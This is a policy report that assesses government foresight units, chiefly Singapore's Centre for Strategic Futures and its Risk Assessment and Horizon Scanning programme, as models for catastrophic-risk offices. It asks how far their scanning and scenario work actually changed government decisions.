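# Government foresight units as models for catastrophic-risk offices

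## What foresight units do and why they are proposed as a model

Foresight is the structured study of several possible futures, which governments use to improve present decisions without claiming to know which future will happen. A foresight unit is a government team whose main job is foresight and advice, usually without any power to act on its findings. Singapore's unit, the Centre for Strategic Futures (CSF), is in the Prime Minister's Office. In Britain, the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which supports the government's chief scientific adviser, runs long studies under the name Foresight and trains civil servants in foresight methods. The European Commission and Canada also have units, and a study by the School of International Futures, a British non-profit, compares several governments' arrangements.

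These teams are small, and many of the subjects they study, such as trade, ageing and new technology, develop slowly. Writers on catastrophic risk have still presented some of them as models for a catastrophic-risk office, a proposed permanent government body responsible for dangers like a severe pandemic or a nuclear war. The units appeal as models because their staff are already employed to think about events that have not happened. Whether they are good models depends on whether they changed governments' decisions, which is harder to establish.

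### From scanning to briefing

Foresight units work in different ways, but their job usually runs from searching for early signs to giving a briefing. For example, suppose a mid-sized country's mobile networks, power grid and banks all use satellite signals to synchronise their clocks.

The work starts with horizon scanning, the systematic search for early signs of new risks and opportunities. The Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* (updated October 2025) also advises scanners to look beyond the current parliamentary term. Scanners read trade journals, patent filings and foreign newspapers, and they talk to specialists. In the invented country, a scanner finds an insurer's notice that ships in one strait keep losing their satellite position, and a port's report that its cranes stopped on the same night.

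Someone then has to judge which weak signals, meaning early and ambiguous signs of a change that may later matter, deserve attention, because most lead nowhere. A lenient filter sends ministers too many trivial items, while a strict one discards items that have no precedent. Some groups use a formal procedure to make these judgements. *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk* (Maas, Cooke and colleagues, 2021) describes the one used at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, an academic group that studies threats to human survival. The procedure is called Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. In outline, experts look into the candidate issues and score them alone, discuss the scores and score again, and the organisers combine the results. In the satellite case, the sailors on the panel call the jamming of satellite signals an old nuisance, but a telephone engineer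 points out that mobile masts take their time from the same satellites, and the panel moves jamming to the top of the list.

Scenario planning comes next, which means writing several contrasting accounts of the future and planning for all of them. Planners often draw two large uncertainties as crossed axes and write one account for each quadrant. In the GO-Science guide's example, one axis is whether Britain leads or follows in innovation, and the other is whether nations are open or closed to each other. If Britain follows in a closed world, it has to buy its technology from countries that may not want to sell. The satellite unit could use the same grid, and in its closed quadrants no foreign operator promises to restore a lost signal. The choice of axes matters because planners may never consider a danger unrelated to either one.

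Stress-testing, which some units call wind-tunnelling, means checking whether a policy would still work under each scenario. Suppose the invented government plans to move ambulance and fire radios onto the commercial mobile network. In the open scenarios, the plan works and saves money. In the closed ones, prolonged jamming lets the masts' clocks drift apart, and the radios fail. The government therefore keeps the plan but amends it to fit the masts with clocks that can keep time unaided for a few days.

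The last step is a briefing, which may be a short paper, a seminar or a presentation to a cabinet committee. The unit tells the interior minister, the telecoms regulator and the finance ministry about the clocks, but its authority ends there. Buying them is the job of an owner, the department or official who must act on a finding and answer for the result.

### Forecasts, risk registers and emergency response

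Foresight differs from forecasting, though people often confuse the two. A forecaster gives a probability or a number for a defined event by a certain date, which anyone can check afterwards. *Three lines of defence*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's written evidence to a House of Lords committee in January 2021, gives the Office for Budget Responsibility as an example of good practice. That office publishes economic forecasts and reviews every year how well they matched what happened. Nobody can score a set of four foresight scenarios this way, because they contradict one another by design, so a foresight unit can't build up a track record as a forecaster can and has to show its worth in some other way.

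A national risk register is a government's ranked list of emergencies. Britain's public National Risk Register is based on a confidential National Security Risk Assessment. Registers cover harms that somebody has already described well enough to score, while foresight staff look for harms nobody has listed yet. In *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks*, Boyd and Wilson (2021) complain that registers usually rely on historical data and can seem more precise than they are. The British register they looked at mentioned nuclear attack but not nuclear winter, the global cooling that could follow one. Registers do better than foresight at assigning responsibility, since a risk on the British register normally has a lead department and a foresight scenario has nobody assigned to it.

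Emergency response begins when the event does and depends on command and speed. In the satellite case, the responders hand out spare radios and send engineers to the masts, while the foresight unit could have acted years earlier.

### Why catastrophic risk is hard for departments

A catastrophic risk, such as a severe pandemic, could cause national or global harm far beyond that of ordinary emergencies. Definitions of how much harm qualifies vary widely. Sam Hilton, in evidence to the same Lords inquiry, counted as extreme any risk that could cause thousands of deaths, harm tens of thousands of people or do significant long-lasting damage. Boyd and Wilson reserve "global catastrophic" for the loss of a tenth or more of humanity, or damage in the trillions of dollars, and they treat existential risks, which threaten extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's potential, as a subset. A tenth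 of humanity is now more than 800 million people, so the two death thresholds differ by a factor of roughly a hundred thousand. An office using Hilton's threshold would work on floods and epidemics as well as worse disasters, while under Boyd and Wilson's, Covid-19 would qualify only because of its economic cost.

Wherever the bar sits, ordinary departments handle such risks badly, and rarity is part of the reason. Recchia and Belfield, two Cambridge risk researchers who wrote before Covid-19, observe that each of these events is unlikely taken singly and that many could take decades to arise, well beyond the time scales of politics. The arithmetic shows how that misleads. Maas and colleagues cite models that put the chance of nuclear war as high as 1.17% a year. If that held steady, the chance over a five-year parliament would be 1 − 0.9883⁵, just under 6%. Over a life of 78 years it would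 be 1 − 0.9883⁷⁸, about 60%. A minister and a newborn child can look at the same number and reasonably see different things in it. (The figure is a top-end estimate, and nobody can check it against a run of past nuclear wars.)

The risks also cross departmental boundaries. Boyd and Wilson cite New Zealand's response to Covid-19, which relied on closing the border and managing quarantine. Decision-makers there had not contemplated these measures beforehand, and neither is solely a health ministry's responsibility. Boyd and Wilson argue that assigning extreme risks to individual departments will never be enough, because daily operations take priority and every department thinks its own risks are the important ones, so nobody ranks all the risks together.

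Departments that prepare for rare catastrophes also get little feedback. A flood agency finds out most winters whether its defences held, but a department responsible for a once-in-two-centuries event may go through several generations of staff without learning whether its plan was any good. If prevention works, the money spent on it looks wasted. Ord gives the example of volcanic ash, which British officials added to the National Risk Assessment in 2012, after the Icelandic eruptions of 2010 and 2011, although evidence from the 1700s had long pointed to the danger. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, drew on interviews and a roundtable with officials and outside experts and found that departments generally struggled to prioritise risks over daily pressures, and that preparedness was usually assessed only once a crisis had begun.

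In its 2021 call for evidence on a resilience strategy, the British government suggested that planning for statistically unlikely existential risks might not be practicable. Maas and colleagues answer that the American and European space agencies plan for a large asteroid strike, which has perhaps one chance in a million of happening this century, and that several other risks are far likelier. They accept that planning for supernovae may be impracticable. Their case for planning is persuasive, but it doesn't explain how officials can tell a good plan from a bad one when no event will test it. Foresight units face the same problem.

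### What the proposals borrow

A report for national policy-makers by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk sets out five pillars for understanding global catastrophic risks. One is better futures analysis, or foresight, to alert policy-makers to emerging issues. The others concern risk management, decision-making, an integrated view of extreme risks, and scientific capability.

Recchia and Belfield, writing about that report for a general audience, name specific institutions. They praise Britain's all-hazards risk assessment, Finland's parliamentary Committee for the Future and Singapore's CSF, which they describe as leading in horizon scanning. "This is not prediction," they add, but thinking about what may be coming and using that to inform policy. Their three sentences on CSF don't mention any decision that Singapore made differently because of the unit, so the passage is good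 evidence that CSF had a reputation among risk researchers but no evidence about its effects.

Boyd and Wilson go into institutional detail and are less enthusiastic about foresight units as a model. They argue that a body for extreme risks should be anticipatory, central, coordinating, apolitical, transparent, adaptive and accountable. Their appendix lists what other countries have, including CSF, Singapore's Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning programme (RAHS), GO-Science and the Finnish committee. They conclude that all of these fall short of the functions they want. They draw on foresight units for the anticipatory part and some ideas about structure, and look elsewhere for the rest.

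They favour a parliamentary commissioner for extreme risks, probably with a select committee alongside. They acknowledge that advice from outside the core of government "could be ignored", as they think has sometimes happened to New Zealand's parliamentary commissioner for the environment. Advice from inside government is vulnerable too. The prime minister's chief science adviser produced a series of reports on risk, but it stopped when the adviser's term ended and the government changed.

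Ord's evidence to the Lords includes three proposals for foresight work. He asks for a new body, with six experts, to track progress in AI and its effects on society, at £570,000 a year. He wants an independent red team, a group that looks for weaknesses in plans, to run frequent exercises on scenarios such as a long national loss of internet access, at £788,000 a year. He also recommends research on long-range forecasting in the style of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose tournaments require numerical predictions that can turn out wrong. The AI body and the red team would together take up about a sixth of his £8.26 million annual budget.

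Much of the rest goes to people who are responsible for risks and people who check their work. Eight small Risk Ownership Units would sit inside departments, a Deputy National Security Adviser with an office of eleven would be responsible for the whole system, and an independent institute would audit it. The reason, Ord writes, is that decision-makers in Britain need better incentives to act on foresight tools, as well as better tools.

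The same view runs through *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021), the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's roadmap for the British government. Its costed list includes £600,000 a year for foresight and progress tracking in AI research, £800,000 for red-teaming and £8.3 million for better assessment and ownership of extreme risks, with a Chief Risk Officer at the top. According to the roadmap, Britain identifies risks reasonably well by international standards, but the National Security Risk Assessment and the National Risk Register have technical flaws, including difficulty in capturing extreme risks. It also argues that government needs stronger accountability across departments to ensure that somebody addresses the risks and plans adequately for them. If this is right, a new office that copied only the scanning and the scenarios might help with the technical flaws but would not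 strengthen accountability.

The UK House of Lords committee report *Preparing for extreme risks* argued that government should build general preparedness instead of trying to forecast and mitigate discrete risks one by one, because threats are increasingly unpredictable. This is a stronger argument against risk registers and forecasts than against foresight, since stress-testing is one way to find out which capacities would help in many futures. But foresight and preparedness compete for money, and a finance minister with a few million to spend could fairly ask whether a scanning team or a stock of spare equipment would save more people.

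Scanning from outside government would not settle who acts, either. The 2021 call for evidence expected academic centres to monitor existential risks and report changes in their likelihood. Maas and colleagues, whose centre was among those named, asked how the government would expect to react if one of these centres reported a sudden change.

### Four tests of influence

The claim that a foresight unit "influenced policy" can mean many things, so this report applies four tests to each case: whether decision-makers read the work, whether policy documents cited it, whether a decision changed because of it, and whether the country had capacity that reflected the work when the event it dealt with occurred.

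In the satellite clock example, the unit sends its paper to ministers in March 2031. The interior minister's copy comes back with a note in the margin, so the paper meets the test of being read. That autumn the national resilience strategy cites it in a footnote. The following year the telecoms regulator orders operators to fit every mast with a clock that can run unaided for three days, which counts as a changed decision. In 2036 jamming blocks the satellite signal for two days. Only a third of the masts have their clocks because the finance ministry spread the money over ten years, and ambulance radios fail across most of the country.

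The unit could truthfully list the margin note, the footnote and the order in its annual report, but through no fault of its own it mostly failed on capacity, which was the purpose of the exercise. A warning can also do well on capacity and badly on the other measures. For example, an engineer who heard the unit's talk might have fitted the clocks at her own company without any citation.

A drawback of the capacity test for catastrophic risks is that the event may not come for a century. Until it does, an audit or a realistic exercise has to substitute for it, such as switching off the satellite signal to one district for a day and counting the working radios.

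Even passing all four tests would not prove that the unit caused anything. The regulator in the invented case might have been consulting on backup clocks since 2029, or might have acted because of an outage in a neighbouring country that winter or hard lobbying by a clock manufacturer. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the paper. Ministers also tend to commission foresight on matters that already worry them, so foresight and action will often occur together even where the foresight added nothing. Much of the published evidence comes from the units themselves or from reviews they commissioned, and both have reasons to judge the units favourably.

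Evidence that a briefing changed a decision is stronger when the department had refused to spend money and reversed itself soon after the briefing than when it was already moving towards spending. Testimony from the official who made the decision is stronger than testimony from the unit, especially if the official volunteers it. Dated drafts also help, as does comparison with a similar department that never got the briefing.

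Practitioners reply that a search for documents misses how foresight works. GO-Science writes that the discussion and debate behind foresight outputs "are often as important as the outputs themselves". It therefore runs monthly introductory sessions, a three-week online course and a network of officials across departments. It says it wants all civil servants to routinely consider future change in their advice and spending. On this account, foresight exercises influence policy by changing how officials think. For example, an official who took part in the satellite exercise might ask in an unrelated procurement meeting two years later what happens if the clocks drift. The question could slightly change the contract without appearing in the minutes.

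This probably happens, and the four tests will undercount it. But a unit whose only influence is invisible leaves the same records as a unit with no influence, so the reply cannot count as evidence for any particular unit. It can still be checked, because if the habit is real, departments whose staff went through the exercises should ask different questions about their plans than departments whose staff did not, and over the years they should hold different spare capacity.

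## Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures

Singapore's government has practised foresight since the late 1980s, and CSF is now its central foresight unit. Two official histories, an essay by CSF's founder and a set of staff slides explain the unit's methods in detail but include only a few sentences on results. There is much less independent scholarship, partly because the government does not publish its finished scenarios.

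### From the Ministry of Defence to the Prime Minister's Office

The programme grew out of defence purchasing. Singapore's Ministry of Defence had to plan its acquisitions 10 to 15 years ahead, and in the 1980s Peter Ho, then a deputy secretary, wrote a paper suggesting that it use scenarios, as the oil company Royal Dutch Shell did. The ministry set up a Scenario Planning Branch, which worked mainly on security. This account comes from the Public Service Division's *Conversations for the Future* (2011), the official history of the period, for which Ho wrote the introduction. In 1991 the government decided to try the method more widely, and in 1993 it approved scenarios as a tool for long-term policy. Officials visited Shell's planners in London, and Singapore joined the Global Business Network, a consultancy whose other members were companies.

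In 1995 the government moved the work to the Prime Minister's Office and named the new team the Scenario Planning Office. Adrian Kuah, a CSF strategist, argues in *Foresight and Policy* (2013) that the move changed the subject matter, because an office that looked across the whole government was almost bound to go beyond defence to housing, education and identity. While preparing the first national scenarios, the team found that senior decision-makers watched geopolitics and the economy closely and paid less attention to whether people felt they belonged in Singapore. The two 1997 scenarios were therefore about belonging. In "Hotel Singapore" the country is rich and cosmopolitan, but its citizens feel no more attached to it than guests do to a hotel. In "A Home Divided" people identify with their own communities more than with the nation. In 1997 the government also approved a process called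 "Scenarios to Strategy", which required ministries to review their strategies against the scenarios.

The office became the Strategic Policy Office in 2003 and took on more of the follow-up. It formed teams from several agencies to work on problems such as the position of middle-income workers. It also began working with the Ministry of Finance to connect planning to the budget. Each ministry receives a spending ceiling and decides how to allocate its funds within it.

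By then Ho had doubts about scenarios. He writes in the official history that the method had failed to anticipate the Asian financial crisis of 1997, the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the SARS epidemic of 2003, because planners tend to extrapolate from forces they can already see. A national exercise also took about two years, with little chance to revise it along the way. One response was the RAHS programme, which began in 2004 and used software to search for weak signals. Another was CSF, a small think tank that the government set up inside the Strategic Policy Office in early 2009, with the freedom to study matters that nobody yet considered urgent.

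RSPRC's *The 30-Year History of Singapore's Foresight Planning*, a critical account from a research centre at National Taiwan University, complicates Ho's explanation. In this account, when the September 2001 attacks happened, Singapore's planners were working on new scenarios and trying to convince colleagues that terrorism was likely. If so, the planners had already thought of at least one of the shocks on Ho's list but had not yet persuaded their colleagues, a problem that better scanning would not have solved.

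CSF last moved on 1 July 2015, when it joined the new Strategy Group in the Prime Minister's Office, which coordinates planning across government.

### How a finding travels

CSF calls its methods Scenario Planning Plus. The "plus" refers to the tools it added to scenarios after the shocks of the early 2000s. The toolkit covers six tasks: defining the focus, scanning, making sense of the results, developing possible futures, designing strategies and monitoring. For example, the Cynefin framework sorts problems by how clear cause and effect are, so that officials don't apply a routine procedure to a problem that needs experiment. Backcasting starts from a future that people want or fear and works backwards to the steps that would lead there.

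CSF's work on automation and jobs came out of its searches for "emerging strategic issues", which could have a large effect but are not yet on ministries' agendas. The Centre for Strategic Futures' *Conversations for the Future* (2017), the second official history, describes the 2013 round, in which staff spent 18 months collecting 49 issues and printed them on cards. Senior officials then ranked the issues by their effect on Singapore, their likelihood, and the "institutional surprise" they would cause, meaning how far an event would catch agencies off guard despite existing safeguards. CSF commissioned longer studies, which it calls deep dives, on issues that seemed to merit them, including automation.

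The Ministry of Manpower, which set up its own futures unit in 2013, worked with CSF on a study of automation and on scenarios of the labour market in 2025. In 2016 the ministry built a game in which players looked for jobs or hired staff in three different futures, and CSF then adapted it for senior officials. The ministry responsible for the subject took part from an early stage, so it was likely to take responsibility for the finding.

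Ranking issues partly by likelihood tends to push rare disasters down the list, however bad they would be. The later version of the exercise avoided this by having agencies rate issues only on impact and surprise. CSF also shortened the cycle to three months. In the latest round described in the 2017 history, staff found 40 issues, of which 18 rated high on impact and surprise, and commissioned deep dives on nine.

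The Strategic Futures Network carries findings to the ministries. CSF founded it in October 2009 on the model of a British network, and each ministry sends a deputy secretary, the rank just below its top civil servant. The Public Service Division explains that CSF wanted members who could assign staff and money. The Head of the Civil Service chairs the meetings, which were originally held every two months. Several members later opened futures units, including those in the finance and environment ministries, and by 2017 more than a dozen agencies were doing their own futures work.

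CSF spreads its methods further down the civil service through its FutureCraft courses at the Civil Service College, and more than a hundred officers a year attend at least one. The introductory course was originally for futures staff, but since 2014 it has also admitted policy and operations officers. The OECD's *The Centre for Strategic Futures in Singapore* adds that officials work at CSF for a time before moving elsewhere in government, where they can speak up for it. Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, claims that success in Singapore's civil service correlates with ability in foresight. That would be a strong incentive to learn it, though the correlation may arise because managers send their most promising staff on the courses.

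The last stage is the national planning cycle. CSF writes national scenarios every three to five years. *Futures Thinking in the Singapore Government* (Johari and Wee, 2024), a presentation by two officials for a United Nations webinar, describes CSF's role as translating long-term scenarios and uncertainties into nearer-term insights for planners. After completing a set of national scenarios in 2017, CSF worked with colleagues in the Strategy Group to identify strategies that needed review, and it discussed the scenarios with individual agencies. CSF acknowledges that there is "no fixed formula" for getting from scenarios to strategy. The official histories describe this step far less fully than the card decks and games, although it determines whether the scenarios change anything.

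### One director, ten staff

Charlene Han is both Director of Futures and Director of Strategic Planning in the Strategy Group, according to the *Who We Are* page of the Centre for Strategic Futures (CSF). Her planning team coordinates the choice of national priorities and aligns ministries' work with them. CSF has its own head, Terence Poon.

The double post shortens the route from research to decision, because a finding that persuades Han can go into the planning process without a second director's agreement. It also creates a conflict, since CSF exists to challenge the assumptions behind current plans and its director helps to produce those plans. CSF wrote in 2017 that it needed some independence from the current preoccupations of policy units, but in the same volume it welcomed its move to the Strategy Group for giving it "heightened sensitivity to the concerns of the day". Both aims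 are reasonable, but a small team will struggle to achieve them together when a planning deadline is close. The arrangement dates back to at least 2011, when the director of the Strategic Policy Office, which already handled strategy, led CSF together with a centre head.

CSF has about ten staff, according to Johari and Wee. It was the same size five years earlier, when Ho described it in an interview with GovInsider's *Revealed* marking the unit's tenth year. He saw a temptation to expand so that it could study more problems, and a danger that a larger CSF would become an ordinary part of the bureaucracy.

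Neither the 2011 history nor the 2024 slides gives a budget. As a very rough guide, ten people would cost about £950,000 a year at the rate Ord assumed for his proposed AI body. The unit also uses a lot of other people's time. More than 80 officers from across government helped with the research for the 2017 scenarios, and over a thousand have played the game that CSF based on them.

### Policies that insiders credit to the scenarios

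Ho told GovInsider that CSF never takes credit for a policy or strategy. This is probably sensible, because a ministry is more likely to use an idea if it can call the idea its own. But the practice leaves outsiders with very little to check. Johari and Wee say one of CSF's difficulties is that the "long-tail effects" of foresight make its impact hard to observe. The OECD writes that CSF plays a key role in strategy across the whole government, but its account doesn't name a policy that CSF changed.

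The Centre for Strategic Futures' clearest claim is that the 1997 scenarios informed policy thinking. Its example is the National Volunteer and Philanthropy Council, which the government "eventually" set up to encourage volunteering and a sense of community.

Decision-makers almost certainly read these scenarios. The planners usually interviewed ministers and permanent secretaries at the start and showed them the results at intervals, and ministries then had to review their strategies. Kuah called the 1997 set the most memorable and influential of all. RSPRC's description of them draws on a National Archives record about the formation of the Singapore 21 Committee, so the scenarios were probably in circulation when the government decided to hold the Singapore 21 national consultation of 1999.

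The evidence linking the scenarios to the volunteering council is weaker. CSF claimed the link 20 years after the scenarios and cites no official, date or draft to support it. A government worried about community spirit had reasons to found such a body without any scenario. The proposal sent to ministers would help settle the matter, especially if it mentioned "Hotel Singapore" or if an earlier version had recommended something else.

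Capacity is harder to judge. Kuah wrote in 2013 that recent events had shown the 1997 scenarios to be "extremely prescient". RSPRC also thinks they came true, but treats this as a failure, because the government had 20 years to prevent a future it feared. It cites a member of parliament who quoted a 30-year-old comparing Singapore to a six-star hotel, perfect for those who could pay the room rate. If the scenarios were accurate forecasts, the policies that followed them did not do enough. But RSPRC's evidence is slight. It consists of one remark and some rankings of income inequality, which don't measure attachment to a country. A survey that had asked Singaporeans the same questions about belonging since the 1990s would be a better test.

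CSF makes a more modest claim for its 2010 scenarios, one of which, "Brittle Red Dot", described a Singapore torn apart by xenophobia. CSF used the scenarios in discussions with officials across ministries and public agencies, and it calls these discussions prescient because they anticipated the need to improve relations between locals and foreigners in the following years. This passes the test of being read, but it does not show that anyone cited the scenarios or changed a decision because of them, and CSF does not name a measure that resulted. The warning was not especially early either, since in 2011 the Public Service Division listed tensions over an influx of foreigners among the country's existing challenges. CSF itself observes that its scenarios closely track the concerns of their day, so it is hard to separate the scenarios' effect from that of the concerns.

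The evidence is stronger for the research on automation. The Ministry of Manpower took part, so the work reached people with authority over the subject. In 2016 the ministry's futures unit worked on a pilot programme in entrepreneurship for older professionals, and in 2017 it studied freelancers who find work through online platforms. Both activities came soon after the scenarios, but CSF does not say that the scenarios led to the pilot, and the ministry might have run it anyway, so the third test remains open. Passing the fourth would require evidence that older workers in Singapore coped better with automation than they otherwise would have.

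The official histories often credit particular improvements in preparedness to crises. The Public Service Division writes that without SARS, Singapore's response to the H1N1 influenza outbreak "would not have been as aggressive and proactive". The food agency opened its horizon-scanning unit in 2010 because melamine, an industrial chemical, had been found in Chinese milk powder and pet food. These statements are more convincing than the claims made for scenarios, because officials who were promoting foresight had no reason to credit something else.

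### The 2008 financial crisis

People who recommend Singapore's model sometimes say that foresight helped the country recover faster from the 2008 financial crisis. The claim has no clear origin, and the officials who wrote about foresight just after the crisis did not make it.

In *Thinking About the Future* (2010), published in the civil service journal ETHOS, Ho used the crisis as an example of failure. He pointed out that the few people who had foreseen it were ignored, and asked why Singapore was still not fully adept at anticipating the future after years of scenario workshops. A year later, the Public Service Division noted that the forces behind the crisis, including global trade imbalances and the spread of new financial products, had been known beforehand, but that it would have taken extraordinary imagination to predict a crisis from them. It doubted that the government would have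 acted differently even if its scenarios had identified the risk, because precautions are expensive and no single country can fully protect itself from a global crisis.

CSF opened in early 2009, after the crisis had begun, so any credit for preparation would have to go to the Strategic Policy Office, the earlier scenarios or RAHS.

Singapore's foresight work might have helped even without prediction. The government had been linking its planning to its budget since 2003, and officials from different ministries had worked together on scenarios for more than a decade. They might therefore have agreed on a response faster than officials who had never done so. This is plausible, but so are explanations unrelated to foresight. Singapore depends heavily on trade, so its economy could be expected to recover when world demand did. Asian governments had also built up their foreign reserves after the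 1997 crisis, in reaction to a disaster they had already suffered.

To show that foresight helped, someone would first have to define recovery, for example as the time until output returned to its previous peak, and compare Singapore with other trading economies such as Hong Kong, Taiwan and South Korea. If Singapore recovered faster, they would then have to identify the measures that made the difference and find dated papers showing that officials had prepared them before the crisis because of scenario work. Testimony from the finance officials who chose the measures would help, particularly if they could say what they would have done without the scenarios.

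Comparing agencies within the government would be difficult for 2008, because "Scenarios to Strategy" had applied to ministries generally since 1997 and no obvious group lacked exposure to scenarios. The later spread of futures units is more useful because agencies opened them in different years. The food agency opened one in 2010, the manpower and transport ministries in 2013 and the police in 2014. Researchers could compare how agencies with and without such units had prepared for a later shock, such as Covid-19. They would have to allow for the possibility that agencies that opened units first were already better at planning.

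### Peter Ho and the limits of copying

*The adoption and institutionalization of governmental foresight practices in Singapore* (Choo and Fergnani, 2021) examines why the practice lasted. Choo and Fergnani analysed documents, interviewed 11 elite informants and identified five factors. The most basic was the work of what they call institutional entrepreneurs, people inside an organisation who establish a new practice and win acceptance for it. These officials justified foresight by appealing to Singapore's sense of its own vulnerability, an argument welcomed by technocrats who wanted steady economic progress. Choo and Fergnani caution that their findings rest on their own interpretation and need checking by other methods.

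Ho fits this description closely. After introducing scenarios at the Ministry of Defence, he became its top civil servant, held the same rank at the foreign ministry and in national security, and led the whole civil service from 2005 to 2010. Because he was head of the civil service when he founded CSF, he did not need to win that official's support. Other sponsors included Lim Siong Guan, who guided the creation of the Scenario Planning Office in 1995 as permanent secretary in the Prime Minister's Office, and Ho's successor, Peter Ong, who chaired CSF's advisory board.

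CSF has continued for more than 15 years since Ho retired, which suggests that it is more than one man's project. But he is still its senior adviser, so nobody has seen how it would do without him. Much of the testimony about CSF also comes from him. He wrote the 2010 essay, introduced the 2011 history, wrote the foreword to the 2017 one and gave the GovInsider interview. Kuah, too, worked for CSF.

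Singapore's politics may also have helped. The People's Action Party has governed since 1959, so a minister who commissions a 20-year scenario can expect colleagues from the same party to be in office for much of that time. Where power changes hands, a new government may see a foresight unit as its predecessor's project. The New Zealand science adviser's discontinued reports on risk are an example.

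Civil servants did most of the work to introduce foresight in Singapore, and many democracies have a permanent civil service that could do the same. But Choo and Fergnani's findings suggest that Singapore's sense of vulnerability may be harder to reproduce than its organisational structure. A large, secure country would need another argument for foresight that its officials found equally convincing.

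Long rule by one party also has a drawback for foresight. Ho warned that planners who question the official view of the future risk being seen as unrealistic, which gives them a reason to make scenarios more palatable. Opposition parties, universities and the press can correct for this if they see the scenarios. RSPRC notes that Singapore no longer publishes them and that citizens take no part in writing the national set. However, CSF has released its research cards, and a government consultation in 2012 and 2013 involved over 46,000 people. Choo and Fergnani find that foresight is underdeveloped in Singapore's private sector and universities, so few local experts may be able to challenge the government's version.

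Singapore's small size makes coordination easier. One deputy secretary from every ministry can fit in a single meeting, and the national government has no states or provinces to win over. But size also limits the dangers that Singapore tries to address. CSF's staff wrote in 2011 that they mostly adapted to global changes that a "little red dot" could hardly control. The official history gives the example of an asteroid that could destroy the Earth, and concludes that the cost of preparing is prohibitive. Ho made the same point, specifically about Singapore. The American and European space agencies do plan for asteroids. A larger country that copied CSF's methods without reconsidering which risks it could help prevent might leave out the ones that a catastrophic-risk office exists to address.

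## Singapore's Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning programme

Some of the tools that CSF added to scenario planning came from Singapore's older Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning programme (RAHS). RAHS began in 2004 in the National Security Coordination Secretariat, the part of the Prime Minister's Office that coordinates the security agencies. It had a staff and a software system that helped analysts find weak signals and discuss them with colleagues elsewhere in government. Its founders wanted warning of epidemics and terrorist attacks, so its original job was closer than CSF's to that of a catastrophic-risk office. Covid-19 has since given RAHS a test that most foresight programmes never face.

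### Terrorism, SARS and Total Information Awareness

Singapore reviewed its national security arrangements in 2004 and created the Secretariat that August. According to *Thinking about the Future: Strategic Anticipation and RAHS* (2008), which the Secretariat published with a local research school, the government identified risk assessment and horizon scanning as an important new capability. The volume traces the need for this capability to SARS and earlier surprises, such as the fall of Indonesia's President Suharto and Singapore's experience with the militant network Jemaah Islamiyah.

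Peter Ho gave a more personal account in a 2007 speech that the volume reprints. After September 2001 he wanted something to complement scenarios, and he met people who looked for patterns in information. Dave Snowden, then at IBM, explained the Cynefin framework, which Ho at first found "quite incomprehensible". Snowden held workshops for several ministries around 2003, with few tangible results. John Petersen, an American futurist, proposed a Surprise Anticipation Centre, which officials renamed the Horizon Scanning Centre. Jeff Jonas had written software that connected databases to expose cheats in Las Vegas casinos, and he persuaded Ho that the software would have identified all but one of the September 11 hijackers.

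Ho's most controversial contact was John Poindexter, a retired admiral and former national security adviser to President Reagan. Poindexter ran Total Information Awareness at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. *Singapore, the social laboratory* (Harris, 2014) describes a system that would have collected emails, phone logs, airline bookings, card payments and medical reports. Analysts would have written scenarios of possible plots, and the system would have searched the records for the traces those plots would leave. When journalists revealed the project, some members of Congress and civil liberties groups called for its closure. Harris reports that it closed in name only, because sympathetic lawmakers split it up in late 2003 and moved the parts into classified programmes under the National Security Agency.

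Singapore took mostly people and ideas from Poindexter's project. Petersen and Snowden, who developed the RAHS system with Singapore's defence laboratories, had both been consultants on it, according to The Register (2007). Poindexter advised RAHS after he left DARPA in 2003. Ho recalls that Poindexter mainly gave advice on continued testing and on the habits that keep agencies from sharing what they know. Ho called RAHS "a very modest version" of the American system.

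Harris and Ho disagree about when Poindexter briefed Ho. Harris puts the meeting in October 2002, ten days after bombs in Bali killed 202 people, and presents Ho as urgently looking for a way to detect terrorists. Ho puts it in July, which would rule out Bali as the motive, though he asked his audience to forgive a faulty memory. Either way, he was interested in the American project before SARS reached Singapore, and the epidemic then convinced him that the government should start scanning.

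In early 2005 Peter Schwartz, formerly a scenario planner at Shell, ran a workshop to bring these thinkers' ideas together, with mixed results. When officials firmed up the project in mid-2005, Ho met "general scepticism all round" and sensed that the people approving it were leaving the responsibility to him. Developers finished a baseline version of the software in October 2007, more than four years after SARS. A less senior sponsor might well have lost the argument, so RAHS, like CSF, owed much to Ho's rank.

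### How the software worked

Humera Khan, who assessed the software for the 2008 volume, lists five components: collecting information, building models, monitoring, discovering patterns and collaborating. The system took in text, mainly from open sources. Officials later told Harris that a significant portion came from public material such as news reports, blogs, Facebook and Twitter. Language-processing programs sorted the text, and analysts could search it, arrange it on a timeline or draw networks of the people and organisations it mentioned. Items also carried tags for their content and context. If several provincial newspapers reported an unexplained pneumonia, for example, an analyst could see the "hospital" and "rumour" tags begin to cluster.

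The analyst then built a model of the problem. One kind, the system map, showed factors as points joined by arrows. A blue arrow meant that two factors rose and fell together, and a red arrow meant that they moved in opposite directions. Following the arrows could reveal loops. In an epidemic, for instance, more infections cause more fear, which keeps people at home and so reduces infections.

Another kind of model, the option space, was built by listing several possible states for each factor and looking for combinations that made sense. Five factors with four states each give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, far too many to write up as scenarios. Analysts therefore judge the states in pairs and strike out the pairs that could not occur together. Five factors form ten pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of states, so 160 judgements are enough to screen all 1,024 combinations.

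Khan pointed out that these models could not simulate how a situation would develop. A system map had no time delays, so everything in it happened at once. This is a serious weakness for epidemics, where the outcome depends on how fast cases double and how late the response begins. She recommended that the programme consider adding techniques such as system dynamics, which tracks delays and accumulating quantities, and agent-based modelling, which follows many interacting individuals.

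Once a model existed, the system could compare new text with the patterns the analyst had chosen to watch. In a tool called the Ranking Builder, the analyst arranged indicators in a tree, gave each a weight and set a threshold for the total score. The tool alerted the analyst when incoming data pushed the score near or over the threshold. Analysts in other agencies could open and change the same model over a classified network. The planned network included agencies working on counter-terrorism, disease surveillance, computer security, shipping, energy and education.

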